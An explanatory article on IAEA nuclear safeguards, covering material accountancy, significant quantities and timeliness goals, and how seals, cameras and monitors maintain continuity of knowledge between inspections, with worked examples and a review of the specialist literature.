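# Containment, surveillance and continuity of knowledge in nuclear safeguards

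## What nuclear safeguards check, and the gap between inspections

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. IAEA inspectors count and measure uranium and plutonium at reactors, fuel plants and stores. They are at most of these sites for a few days a year. For the rest of the year, the IAEA depends largely on seals, cameras and unattended instruments to show whether anyone has moved or opened what the inspectors measured. This practice is called containment and surveillance, or C/S. Its purpose is continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken justification for treating an earlier finding about an item as still true.

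### What a state declares

The Agency's right to inspect comes from agreements with individual states. Most of these follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Article III of the treaty requires every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). A comprehensive safeguards agreement puts this duty into practice. Under it, a state sends the Agency an initial report of its nuclear material, describes the design of the facilities that hold it, runs a national system of accounts and reports later changes in its stocks. Inspectors compare the reports with what they find on site.

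In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements, according to its summary of findings for that year. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items and facilities, and the nuclear-weapon states accept them under voluntary offers. The total had risen to 192 by July 2026, according to *Viewpoint*, an article by IAEA safeguards evaluator Kristine Madden. Many of these states have little or no nuclear material to inspect. In mid-2025, 99 of them had a "small quantities protocol" in operation, which simplifies safeguards for such states.

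Diversion is the removal of declared nuclear material from peaceful use. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the purpose of a comprehensive agreement is to detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities of material for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Because the purpose can be unknown, inspectors do not have to find a weapon or a motive, only that declared material is missing and the state cannot account for it.

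A state might also hold material that it never declared. The Agency looks for such material using satellite images, environmental samples and, where the state has accepted an additional protocol, wider access to places and information. Seals and cameras help much less with this, since the Agency can only seal a container it knows about. The Agency's yearly conclusions therefore distinguish between all material and declared material. For 2024 it concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For 92 other states with comprehensive agreements, it drew that conclusion only about *declared* material.

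### The material balance

The basic method of safeguards is nuclear material accountancy: measuring and recording stocks and flows so that losses show up. Take a plant that makes reactor fuel containing plutonium. It opens the year with 120.0 kilograms of plutonium, receives 45.0 and ships 60.0, so the books should show 105.0 kilograms at the end. The operator then stops work, cleans out the equipment and measures everything on hand. The result is 104.7 kilograms. Accountants call the missing 0.3 kilograms "material unaccounted for":

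opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock = material unaccounted for

120.0 + 45.0 − 60.0 − 104.7 = 0.3 kg

A nonzero figure can arise without diversion, because instruments err, powder sticks to the inside of pipes and glove boxes, and clerks copy numbers wrongly. An operator who removes material can also keep the figure at zero by falsifying a shipment record. Inspectors therefore audit the books and take their own measurements, some with radiation detectors that leave the material intact and some by sending samples to a laboratory. Statisticians then test whether the figure is larger than measurement error can explain.

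How well this works depends on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies, storage casks and transport cylinders are items, which an inspector can count and identify by serial number, checking the contents of a sample. In a store of 560 casks, the count should match the books exactly, and measurement error cannot explain a missing cask. Powders, liquids and gases are bulk material. They flow, mix and cling to surfaces, and they cannot be counted or identified by serial number, so every figure for them has some error. These errors grow with the amount of material that passes through the plant.

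Material can change category. Uranium hexafluoride gas is bulk material while it moves through an enrichment plant, but once the operator has filled a cylinder and closed the valve, the cylinder is an item. A seal then becomes useful, because a measurement of the cylinder can remain valid for as long as there is good evidence that nobody has opened it. Gas still in the pipes keeps moving, so a measurement of it is out of date almost at once.

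### How much, and how soon

No accounting system can detect the loss of every gram on the day it happens, so the Agency sets targets for how much missing material it should detect and how soon. It measures the amount in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The timeliness goal is the longest the Agency aims to take to detect a diversion of a given kind of material.

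| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | one month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium, still inside the fuel | three months |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

The uranium figures count only the isotope uranium-235, so the weight of uranium in one significant quantity falls as enrichment rises. At 4 per cent enrichment, a usual level for power reactors, one significant quantity is 1,875 kilograms of uranium. At 60 per cent, it is about 42 kilograms. A spent fuel assembly from a common type of power reactor holds roughly 4 or 5 kilograms of plutonium, so two assemblies contain about one significant quantity.

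These are working numbers rather than physical thresholds. The 8 kilograms for plutonium include an allowance for what a weapon-maker would lose in processing; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6. The timeliness goals are loosely based on the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The Agency estimates this at seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure oxides, one to three months for spent fuel and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. For metal, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state that had prepared everything else could in principle finish the parts before a monthly check found the loss.

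Accountancy alone is not enough for loose material at a large plant, because the measurement uncertainty can exceed a significant quantity. A large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium, might separate 8,000 kilograms in a year. If the plant can close its balance to within 1 per cent, about what the Agency expects of such plants, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Even so, the Agency routinely prepares a material balance evaluation for every bulk plant with a stock or throughput above one significant quantity, and bases its findings of non-diversion at such plants on these evaluations, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The larger the plant, the more the Agency also needs other evidence of where the material went.

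The IAEA now works out, for each state, the routes by which the government could obtain weapon material and how long each would take. It checks the short routes, and separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, more often and more intensively, so neither target directly determines the schedule of visits. It can also relax the timeliness goal for some material in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. When the IAEA applied its revised planning method to 45 states, the expected number of yearly field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them. Meanwhile, the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing.

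### The days in between

An inspector who measures a can of plutonium oxide on 1 March learns what it contained that day. The one-month goal still applies every day afterwards. Once the inspector leaves the building, the measurement is no longer evidence of what is in the can unless something links the can's later state to that measurement.

The Agency could close the gap by keeping inspectors at the site permanently, and it nearly does so at a few sensitive plants. It could also measure everything again each month, but that would be expensive, would expose people to radiation, and may be barely feasible for spent fuel inside a heavy storage cask. Even then, an operator who knew the date of the next visit could borrow cans from another site for the day, or put dummies in place of real fuel and hope that the inspector's sample missed them. Visits at random times make such tricks riskier, but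 inspectors still would not know what happened on the days they were absent.

The remaining option is to collect evidence that nobody has disturbed the material since the last measurement. For example, inspectors may put video cameras over a spent fuel store or seals on parts of a reactor, according to a tutorial by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. If the evidence holds up, an inspector can still use the March measurement in April, and need only check the seal, review the images and perhaps remeasure a few cans.

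Iran shows what happens when both inspections and the evidence collected between them stop. Inspectors lost access to its stock of highly enriched uranium after the military attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025. According to a report to the Agency's Board of Governors (IAEA, 2026), by the end of July the Agency was reminding the Iranian government that its timeliness goal for such material was one month and that verification was already overdue. Verification remained overdue for the rest of the year. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) noted "with grave concern" that the Agency had been unable to draw any conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. The Agency had not found that the uranium was missing, but it had no means of updating its old measurement.

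### The present scale

In 2025, the most recent year with counts, the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported these figures in *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), from a video that the Agency showed in Vienna that November. The IAEA's fact sheet for 2023 has exact figures for time spent in the field and for facilities that send their data to the Agency remotely. Earlier counts come from the IAEA's fact sheet for 2020 and from an IAEA brochure on 2018 that the American Nuclear Society keeps online.

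| | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | 24,800 | 23,600 | 26,000 | over 24,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,563 | 1,530 | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 137 | 142 | 165 | – |
| Verifications in the field | 3,011 | 2,856 | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 12,767 | 14,302 | – |

The field days give a rough measure of the gap between inspections. In 2023 they averaged between ten and eleven for each of the 1,367 facilities and other locations under Agency safeguards. Inspectors often travel in pairs, so they were probably at a typical site on fewer dates than that. A plant that handles separated plutonium also takes up far more of their time than a university laboratory with a few grams of uranium.

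Between 2018 and 2023, the material under safeguards grew by 11 per cent, from 212,814 to 235,939 significant quantities, most of it plutonium in spent fuel. Days in the field rose by only 5 per cent, while the number of facilities with remote monitoring rose by a fifth. Remote monitoring grew even in 2020, when the pandemic cut field days and inspectors spent 2,362 days in quarantine in the countries they had come to inspect. Although the material has increased, the number of seals has hardly changed in seven years, and the number of cameras has fallen by about a tenth. Fewer cameras need not mean poorer coverage, because one well-placed camera can monitor a whole storage hall.

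In mid-2025 the IAEA had about 55,600 items of safeguards equipment, including computers and laboratory instruments as well as seals and cameras, which had cost over €259 million. They were in use at its headquarters and in 59 states, fewer than a third of those under safeguards. One of the 59 is Ukraine, where war has kept inspectors away from some facilities. The IAEA says its seals, cameras and unattended monitors have played a vital part in preserving continuity of knowledge there. It drew a conclusion about Ukraine's declared material for 2025, but the European Union noted that inspectors still could not reach some of that material and that the IAEA therefore could not give the broader assurance covering all nuclear material in the country.

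## What continuity of knowledge means and what it rests on

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines containment and surveillance by their shared purpose of maintaining continuity of knowledge. Containment means "structural features of a facility, containers or equipment" that serve this purpose "by preventing undetected access to, or movement of, the items". Surveillance means the "collection of information through direct inspector observation or recording devices" about nuclear material, the containment around it, the Agency's equipment or activity at the site.

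The important word in the definition of containment is "undetected". A drum that anyone can open with a spanner still counts as containment, as long as opening it leaves evidence.

The IAEA's Glossary has no entry for continuity of knowledge. Its entry on seals comes closest to defining it, referring to continuity of knowledge of "the identity and integrity of the material concerned", which means that it is the same material and that nobody has removed, added or altered any of it. The omission has no legal consequence, because the Glossary has no legal status, but it matters more than it once did. *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* (Finch, Chernikova and colleagues) quotes an older wording in which containment also served to establish the "physical integrity" of an area or items. The 2022 edition dropped that phrase, so the definition of containment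 now depends entirely on continuity of knowledge, which the Glossary does not define.

Specialists have tried to define continuity of knowledge. *A Global Perspective on Continuity of Knowledge*, by Blair and Rowe, reports on a panel that the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional society, held in 2014 because the term was "often used but rarely defined". The definition put to the panel was a system of data about an item, "uninterrupted and authentic", that gives the IAEA enough insight to conclude definitively that nobody is diverting nuclear material. The report also describes continuity of knowledge as an outcome that inspectors must first attain and then maintain, but a system of data is not an outcome. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, by Bean, Blair and Pickett, avoids this inconsistency by calling it the outcome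 *of* such a system.

Even in that form the definition is hard to meet, since no record of a single item can show that a state is diverting nothing. Blair and Rowe also give a more practical test, under which inspectors have continuity of knowledge as long as they can use data they trust to trace what they now believe back to something they know to be true.

### A sealed drum

Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) illustrates the problem with a teaching exercise. A class puts an item in a box, the instructor takes the box home, and the students must work out how they could tell the next day whether anyone had removed, replaced or altered the item. Inspectors face the same problem over months, and the box belongs to the party they are inspecting.

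Suppose an inspector checks a steel drum that contains 25 kilograms of uranium as oxide powder, enriched to 4 per cent. She weighs the drum, measures its radiation, threads a wire through the locking ring of the lid and joins the ends of the wire in a numbered seal. A camera on the wall photographs the drum every five minutes. When she returns after 90 days, the seal is intact and the camera holds 25,920 pictures, none of which shows anyone touching the drum. She concludes that the contents are unchanged. Her conclusion depends on five premises:

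1. The drum held what the operator had declared when she sealed it.
2. The drum has no opening that the seal and the camera both fail to cover.
3. Anyone who opened or moved the drum would have left a trace.
4. The seal and the camera are the ones she installed, and nobody has altered them.
5. The record covers all 90 days, and someone has reviewed it.

The starting measurement can be wrong. A detector picks up gamma rays only from the outermost few centimetres of uranium powder, so an operator could fill the middle of the drum with depleted uranium, which has little uranium-235 but weighs the same. Inspectors guard against this by combining several kinds of measurement and sending samples from some drums to a laboratory.

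They also cannot measure every drum. To decide how many to check, the IAEA uses the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of drums, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of drums an operator would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity. In a store of 300 such drums, each with 1 kilogram of uranium-235, D is 75. For a β of 10 per cent, the formula gives ten drums. Ten measurements are therefore enough to catch the loss of a whole significant quantity nine times out of ten, but if the operator has emptied only one drum, the chance of finding it is one in thirty. If the inspector then seals the whole store, the seals preserve any error along with everything else. An intact seal is no evidence that the first measurement was right. The Agency even seals some material that nobody has verified, to "freeze" it until inspectors can measure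 it, and in that case there is no earlier finding to preserve.

The drum itself may be the weak point. Someone could leave the lid alone, cut through the base, weld on a patch and repaint it. The IAEA therefore treats the container, the wire and the seal as one sealing system, and inspectors must examine all three. This is hard because plant operators choose the containers. Sandia National Laboratories' trainers considered the problem neglected and asked, "How do you verify a container you don't own?" Inspectors can look for fresh welds and paint. If a container is too heavy to lift, they can seal it to something immovable, so that an intact seal is evidence that nobody has moved it to reach the underside.

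Whether a breach leaves a trace depends partly on how fast it happens. The interval between pictures must be shorter than the fastest possible removal, and inspectors need two pictures to tell which way an item went. If moving the drum out of the room takes at least ten minutes, a camera with a five-minute interval will catch the move at least twice. Lifting the lid and scooping out powder might take three minutes and fall between two pictures, so only the seal gives reliable evidence of that. Before the Agency authorises a device, its own specialists or outside experts look for ways to defeat it.

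Bean and colleagues apply the same reasoning to inspectors' visits. They borrow the signal-processing rule that one must sample a signal at twice its highest frequency to lose no information. They argue that if diverting a significant quantity of fresh reactor fuel would take twelve months, a check every six months is enough. The analogy is loose, since a diversion happens once and is not a repeating signal. Infrequent visits work for the drum because a cut wire stays cut until the inspector arrives, whereas events a camera misses cannot be recovered later.

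An intruder might also replace the seal with a copy bearing the same number, or put a photograph of the drum in front of the camera. Inspectors check for a copied seal by comparing its fine markings with a record from the day they fitted the original. They authenticate the camera's pictures, partly with digital signatures that show whether the pictures came from that camera and whether anyone has changed them. Signatures do not help against the photograph, because the camera would attach valid ones to pictures of it too, so the inspector has to notice that the light in those pictures never changes.

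Finally, the record can have gaps. A power cut or a full memory card stops a camera, and Richter's *Containment and Surveillance* gives three months as an example of how long a device must work without failure while the inspector is away. Backup batteries help, as do state-of-health data, which are regular reports on whether the equipment is working. Even a complete record is useful only once someone reviews it. At two seconds a picture, reviewing the drum's 25,920 pictures would take more than 14 hours, so inspectors use software to select the ones in which something changed.

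### One failure at a time

Now suppose the inspector returns on day 90 and one part of the evidence has failed.

In case (a), the seal is intact, but the camera recorded nothing for six hours. Although the 72 missed pictures are less than 0.3 per cent of the total, ten minutes would have been enough to move the drum. The seal still covered the lid during those six hours, so the inspector has lost only the evidence of where the drum was and whether anyone worked on its walls. She can check the seal's identity and the wire, examine the walls and base with particular care, and compare the camera's state-of-health data with the plant's electrical records to find out why it stopped. If she finds nothing wrong, she still has good reason to believe that the contents are unchanged. That may not be enough where the Agency requires dual C/S, meaning two measures on the same material.

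In case (b), the seal is broken, but the camera record is complete and shows nobody at the drum. This is usually the more serious failure, because someone could have opened the lid between two pictures, and a picture of a closed drum doesn't show how much powder is inside. The pictures may explain the damage, for instance if a passing forklift snagged the wire on day 41, but from that day onwards the inspector has no evidence that the lid stayed shut between pictures. She should weigh and measure the contents again, which is easy with a drum but may be nearly impossible with a cask of spent fuel.

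Bean and colleagues raise almost exactly this case and do not resolve it, but they propose a way to calculate confidence. For a single method, such as a seal, they multiply together the confidence in each thing it depends on. If the five premises each deserved 98 per cent confidence and were independent, the result would be 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. If confidence in any one premise fell to zero, so would the result, which suits the drum because even a perfect seal is worthless if the drum has a hole in it.

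Their rule for combining several methods is less convincing. They take a weighted average:

overall confidence = (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where C is the confidence in each method and w its weight. In case (a), with 90 per cent confidence in the seal, none in the camera and equal weights, the average is 45 per cent. Yet the same drum with the same seal and no camera at all would score 90. A camera failure does not make the seal less reliable, unless someone caused the failure to hide something.

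An average also cannot exceed the score of the best single method, although two independent devices should be harder to defeat than one. If an intruder had a 10 per cent chance of evading the seal and, independently, a 20 per cent chance of evading the camera, the chance of evading both would be 2 per cent. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is a significant simplification and call for a more rigorous analysis.

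### Anomaly and diversion

Neither case shows that anyone took uranium. The IAEA defines an anomaly as either an "unusual observable condition" that might result from diversion or misuse, or a problem that prevents or limits its ability to draw a conclusion about the state. A camera failure can therefore count as an anomaly even if nobody suspects the operator. Evidence of tampering also counts, as does refusing inspectors access they are entitled to.

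The Agency uses a separate term, discrepancy, for an inconsistency within the operator's records, or between the records and what inspectors or their devices find. If nobody can explain a discrepancy, the Agency may determine that declared material is "unaccountably missing".

Richter describes the function of C/S as registering anomalies rather than diversions, and the equipment can do no more than that. A seal shows that a wire was cut and a camera records changes in light, and both can have innocent causes. Workers knock seals off by accident or cut them in an emergency, and the state must then tell the Agency by the fastest means available. If one in a thousand of the roughly 24,000 seals the Agency verifies broke by accident each year, there would be about 24 broken seals even with no diversions. To determine whether material has been diverted, inspectors have to measure it.

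For that, the material has to be there when inspectors arrive. The drum in case (b) is still in the room, but gas in the pipes of an enrichment plant has flowed elsewhere. Curtis (2009), in *The Problem with Continuity of Knowledge in Enrichment Plant Process Monitoring*, argues that any instrument meant to detect problems there needs some way of containing or monitoring the gas until inspectors come. Without one, it is unclear what inspectors can do about an alarm if the storage cylinders later turn out to be in order.

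### Custody, security and fresh measurement

Blair and Rowe distinguish continuity of knowledge from chain of custody by who holds the item. If an inspector carries a few grams of powder from a drum to a laboratory, she has physical control of the sample, and the record of who held it is a chain of custody. The drum stays with the operator, so she can have only continuous information about it, which is continuity of knowledge. Blair and Rowe expect both to be especially important in arms control, where a state may not let inspectors measure a warhead at all.

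Physical security, by contrast, aims to stop thieves with fences, guards and locks, for which the state is responsible. Safeguards must also detect diversion by the state itself, which has the keys. A strong lock is useless to an inspector if the operator can open it without leaving a mark, but a thin wire that anyone can cut with pliers may be very useful. NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* explains that a seal need not prevent access but must record it "in some permanent and unambiguous manner".

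A new measurement on day 90 would show the inspector what is in the drum that day, whatever had happened to the seal and the camera. It could also expose a mistake in the original measurement, which an intact seal cannot do. But it would not show whether the operator had removed the powder on day 20 and returned it on day 80.

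## Containment and surveillance beside nuclear material accountancy

Safeguards agreements rank accountancy above containment and surveillance (C/S). Their model is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 29 provides for accountancy as a measure "of fundamental importance" and for C/S as "important complementary measures". This ranking still holds. The IAEA (2014) assured governments, when explaining its state-by-state planning, that accounting for nuclear material and checking the accounts on site would stay "at the core" of its work.

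Under paragraph 30, the formal result of the Agency's work is a statement, for each material balance area, of how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that amount is. A material balance area is a site, or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. Seals and cameras cannot produce the figure for unaccounted material, but they can make it more believable.

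### What the model agreement allows

The Agency may use containment to define the balance areas. If a storage hall has thick walls and two doors, the walls are a natural boundary, and the operator needs to measure material only at the doors. If one door is an emergency exit, C/S can reduce the work further. A seal on the exit gives inspectors evidence that nothing left that way, so they can concentrate their measurements on the main door, which is a "key measurement point" in the terms of INFCIRC/153. Without that evidence, even a perfectly accurate scale at the main door could miss material that left by the exit. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes the same function in a working plant, where C/S gives assurance that material follows set routes and that the operator accounts for it at the correct points.

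C/S also affects how often inspectors come. The degree of containment is one of the criteria for the number, length and timing of routine inspections, and sealing a store can greatly lower the maximum. Take a store with 900 kilograms of plutonium. As a sealed store, it has a yearly allowance of one sixth of a "man-year", which is 50 inspector-days. If it were not sealed, the rule for other facilities with plutonium would apply:

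30 × √900 = 900 inspector-days

These are maximums, and actual inspection effort can be far lower. Under paragraph 79, even at the maximum, inspections may not go beyond what is "necessary and sufficient to maintain continuity of knowledge" about the material's movements and stocks. Continuity of knowledge, which the Glossary does not define, is therefore part of a legal limit on inspectors.

The Agency's right to use seals is also weaker than its right to measure. Inspectors may independently measure all nuclear material under the agreement, but they may attach seals or install their own equipment only if the state has agreed and the Subsidiary Arrangements (the detailed technical rules that accompany an agreement) specify it. In return, the state must report without delay if the containment has unexpectedly changed so much that unauthorised removal has become possible.

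### What acceptable results save

Suppose a store holds 200 identical containers, each with a quarter of a significant quantity. An operator would have to empty four of them to obtain one significant quantity. In the sampling formula that gave ten measurements for the store of uranium drums, n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), N is now 200 and D is 4. The number of containers to measure depends on the chance of detection that inspectors want:

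90 per cent: 200 × (1 − 0.10^(1/4)) = 87.5, rounded up to 88

20 per cent: 200 × (1 − 0.80^(1/4)) = 10.9, rounded up to 11

At 15 minutes each, 88 measurements take 22 hours and 11 take less than three hours. If inspectors made 88 measurements when they sealed the store, and the seals and camera records have been in order since, they have a reason to make only 11 on later visits.

The numbers are illustrative. The IAEA's Glossary lists reducing the need for remeasurement among the purposes of C/S but gives no percentages. Since 1991 the Agency has had uniform Safeguards Criteria, which specify the inspection activities it considers necessary. Larrimore, who was technical secretary of the project that drafted them, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the Agency used them to plan and evaluate inspections. He defends them against the charge that they were too rigid. The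 Criteria are still used in some states, although the Agency now plans most of its work state by state.

In this example, 11 measurements would miss the four empty containers 80 per cent of the time. An inspector who accepts 11 measurements instead of 88, and still wants 90 per cent confidence, is therefore assuming that the seals and cameras would reveal at least seven breaches in eight. If they missed one in eight, the overall chance of a miss would be 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10. The calculation also assumes that breaches missed by C/S are no harder than others to find by measurement. Specialists have long disagreed about whether anyone can establish what share of breaches C/S would detect.

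### Dual C/S and shared failures

The Agency normally applies dual C/S where material is difficult to verify again, to raise confidence in the results and reduce the need for re-verification. In a dry store of spent fuel, for example, it applies two measures to each cask. Larrimore reported good experience with dual C/S in 1993, after the first two years of the Criteria, and the Agency had refined its rules on it by 1996.

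The benefit depends on whether the two devices fail independently. Suppose a seal and a camera each miss 5 per cent of breaches. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same breach only 0.25 per cent of the time:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

Now suppose that in 1 per cent of breaches a single cause defeats both:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.0125

The pair now misses about 1.25 per cent of breaches, or five in 400 instead of one. Better devices would hardly help, because even if the seal and the camera each missed only 2.5 per cent, the pair would still miss 1.06 per cent, almost all of it from the shared cause.

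Two cameras of the same model, on the same power circuit and with the same software, could fail together for several reasons. A metal seal and a camera share fewer causes of failure, since the seal needs no power and an intruder who can blind the camera still has to defeat the seal's wire. Even so, both can miss a hole in the underside of a cask, so an intruder could get past both devices by exploiting that one weakness.

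Arrangements that reduce inspector visits can also make one device depend on another. Nuclear Engineering International describes an electronic seal that a plant operator could attach or remove in front of an Agency video camera, with no inspector present. The seal records when it is opened and closed, but the evidence that the operator attached it to the right container comes from the camera. If the camera fails while the seal is being attached, the seal's record is much weaker evidence.

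### Whether C/S is still auxiliary

Richter, a German safeguards specialist, argued in 2008 that the legal ranking of C/S below material accountancy no longer matched safeguards practice. He accepted that the agreements give C/S only an auxiliary role, but said their drafters had in mind reactors, fuel factories and enrichment plants where inspectors could still reach, count and sample the material. They had not really considered large reprocessing plants or long-term stores. Much of the world's nuclear material is now inside heavily shielded pipes, or in thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open for a periodic stocktaking.

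Accountancy becomes weak at very large plants. At the reprocessing plant described earlier, which separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, the uncertainty in the balance is 80 kilograms. If this is one standard deviation, and inspectors investigate any apparent loss of more than two standard deviations, or 160 kilograms, measurement error would trigger an investigation in 2.3 per cent of years with no diversion at all. If the operator took 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity, the figure would rise only to 2.9 per cent. The chance of an investigation would reach 90 per cent only if the operator took about 260 kilograms.

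Inspectors also compare their own measurements of individual containers with the operator's figures, which can expose falsified records. But an operator can divert material without falsifying records if the loss is small enough to be hidden by measurement error. The IAEA's Glossary calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) and says the chance of detecting it is low where a large stock or throughput makes the uncertainty large.

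C/S does not replace the material balance, even where the balance is weak. A camera outside a shielded cell cannot measure the plutonium in the solution inside. At a reprocessing plant, C/S supports the balance by showing that material has not bypassed the measuring points. Richter's argument fits the casks better, because once a cask is closed for decades, the accounts only repeat an old measurement, and continued confidence in it depends almost entirely on C/S.

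The IAEA used to aim for a stated probability of detecting a diversion, but it can calculate that probability only where it regularly measures stocks and flows. Richter concludes that no such probability exists for facilities with only qualitative measurements or none, yet these are the facilities where the Agency depends most on C/S.

### Attempts to calculate the assurance

European specialists once expected to be able to quantify the assurance that containment and surveillance (C/S) gives, both alone and combined with accountancy. The European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA) set up a working group on C/S in 1979. *Report on the Work of the ESARDA Working Group* (Crutzen, 1980) lists this among the group's aims, and the group had already decided on a procedure.

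Ellwein, McCord and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Evaluation of Containment and Surveillance Safeguards System Performance*, propose a way to calculate the probability of detection from the amount an operator diverts and the time taken. They assume that the operator chooses the strategy most likely to escape detection, so the result is a worst case. They also allow for false alarms and equipment breakdowns.

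Whether a diverter does better to remove material all at once or in small amounts depends on the instrument. If a radiation detector at a door has a 64 per cent chance of registering 8 kilograms of plutonium but only a 1 per cent chance of registering 1 kilogram, eight trips with a kilogram each would have less than an 8 per cent chance of discovery. Ellwein and colleagues found that spreading a diversion evenly over time is the best strategy against instruments whose performance follows a particular mathematical form. A camera with a 50 per cent chance of catching each trip, whatever the person carries, would catch at least one of the eight more than 99 per cent of the time.

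Their method requires a figure for each instrument's performance, which is the hardest input to obtain. A laboratory can estimate a scale's error by weighing the same object many times. A seal's miss rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how an opponent chooses to attack the seal, and undetected attacks can't be counted. Specialists who test a seal may find a way to defeat it, but this doesn't tell them how often a state would use that method successfully. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing two layouts under the same assumptions than for establishing that either has, say, a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion.

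About thirty years after it began, the ESARDA group had abandoned its original aim. Gonçalves, Funk and Richter, in *The ESARDA Working Group on Containment and Surveillance*, argue that seals and optical surveillance give "non-quantifiable results" which involve some subjective judgement. They consider a quantitative mathematical approach inconceivable. Richter is one of the three, so this is not independent support for his earlier article. They propose instead to list what a particular site requires and rate each device against that list. In a trial, they rated three seals for the lid of a spent fuel cask, with +1 meaning good, +0.5 satisfactory and −1 no compliance.

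| Requirement | Type E metal seal | COBRA fibre-optic seal | VACOSS electronic seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire under 7 mm thick | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Can be checked on site | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Works from 0 to 80 °C | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Works in strong radiation | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Can be read remotely | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Records the time of events | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Reports its own condition | −1 | −1 | +1 |
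| **Total** | **−1** | **−1.5** | **+4.5** |

The electronic seal scores much higher than the others, largely because of which requirements the table lists. Without the last three, which only the electronic seal meets, the metal seal comes first with 2 points and the others have 1.5 each. Adding the scores also lets a convenience such as remote reading offset a failure in strong radiation. The table lists only some of the requirements, and none of those listed concerns how hard the seal is to defeat. Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to compare factors as different as cost, radiation exposure and reliability.

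### Two kinds of reactor and a store

INFCIRC/153 has the same inspection allowance for reactors and sealed stores, although the mix of accountancy and C/S differs considerably between them.

Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which the operator has to shut down and open to change the fuel, typically every 12 to 24 months. Inspectors can then count the fuel assemblies and check their serial numbers, although the plutonium figure for spent fuel is the operator's calculation. Once the operator closes the reactor, a seal can show that nobody has reopened it, while cameras cover the spent fuel pool. If a camera fails, inspectors can still check the spent fuel by the blue glow it produces in the water. Accountancy and C/S support each other at these reactors, and inspectors can usually recover from the loss of one device.

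The operator of an on-load reactor, such as the Canadian CANDU type, replaces small fuel bundles without shutting the reactor down, often a dozen or more in a day. Inspectors therefore depend on radiation detectors that count the bundles as they leave the core and again on their way to the pool. Richter mentions a debate about whether such monitors belong to C/S at all. A bundle counter provides both a number for the accounts and evidence of movement, so the distinction between accountancy and C/S matters less here than in the agreement.

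In a store of sealed casks, nothing should move. Accountancy consists of the measurements made before the casks were closed and a count of the casks afterwards, so containment and surveillance have to provide nearly all the evidence about their contents.

New instruments could make measurement possible again in some of these places. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (Bernstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2009) describes a detector at the San Onofre power station in California. It picked up antineutrinos, nearly massless particles that a running reactor emits in huge numbers and that pass through its shielding. From 24.5 metres away, it showed within five hours whether the reactor had started or stopped. It could also register the change in the core's fuel over about four months, during which the reactor used up 500 kilograms of uranium-235 and produced roughly 80 kilograms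 of plutonium. That much plutonium is ten significant quantities, so the detector was much too coarse to replace a count of the fuel. Such detectors are unlikely to help at a store, because fuel that is no longer in a chain reaction emits far fewer antineutrinos.

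## Seals and tamper-indicating design

A safeguards seal is designed to show whether someone has tampered with the item it is attached to. The IAEA's 2011 handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, states that the Agency's seals provide no physical protection and were never meant to. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) compares them with the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle, which anyone can tear but which the customer will see has been torn.

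Equipment is tamper-resistant if it is hard to break into, and tamper-evident, or tamper-indicating, if breaking in leaves a trace that the intruder cannot remove. A bank vault is tamper-resistant, but a clerk who knows the combination can open and close it without leaving a trace. A plant operator has similar access to the plant, so resistance alone would do little to stop him. Too much resistance could also be dangerous, since workers may have to enter a sealed room in an emergency.

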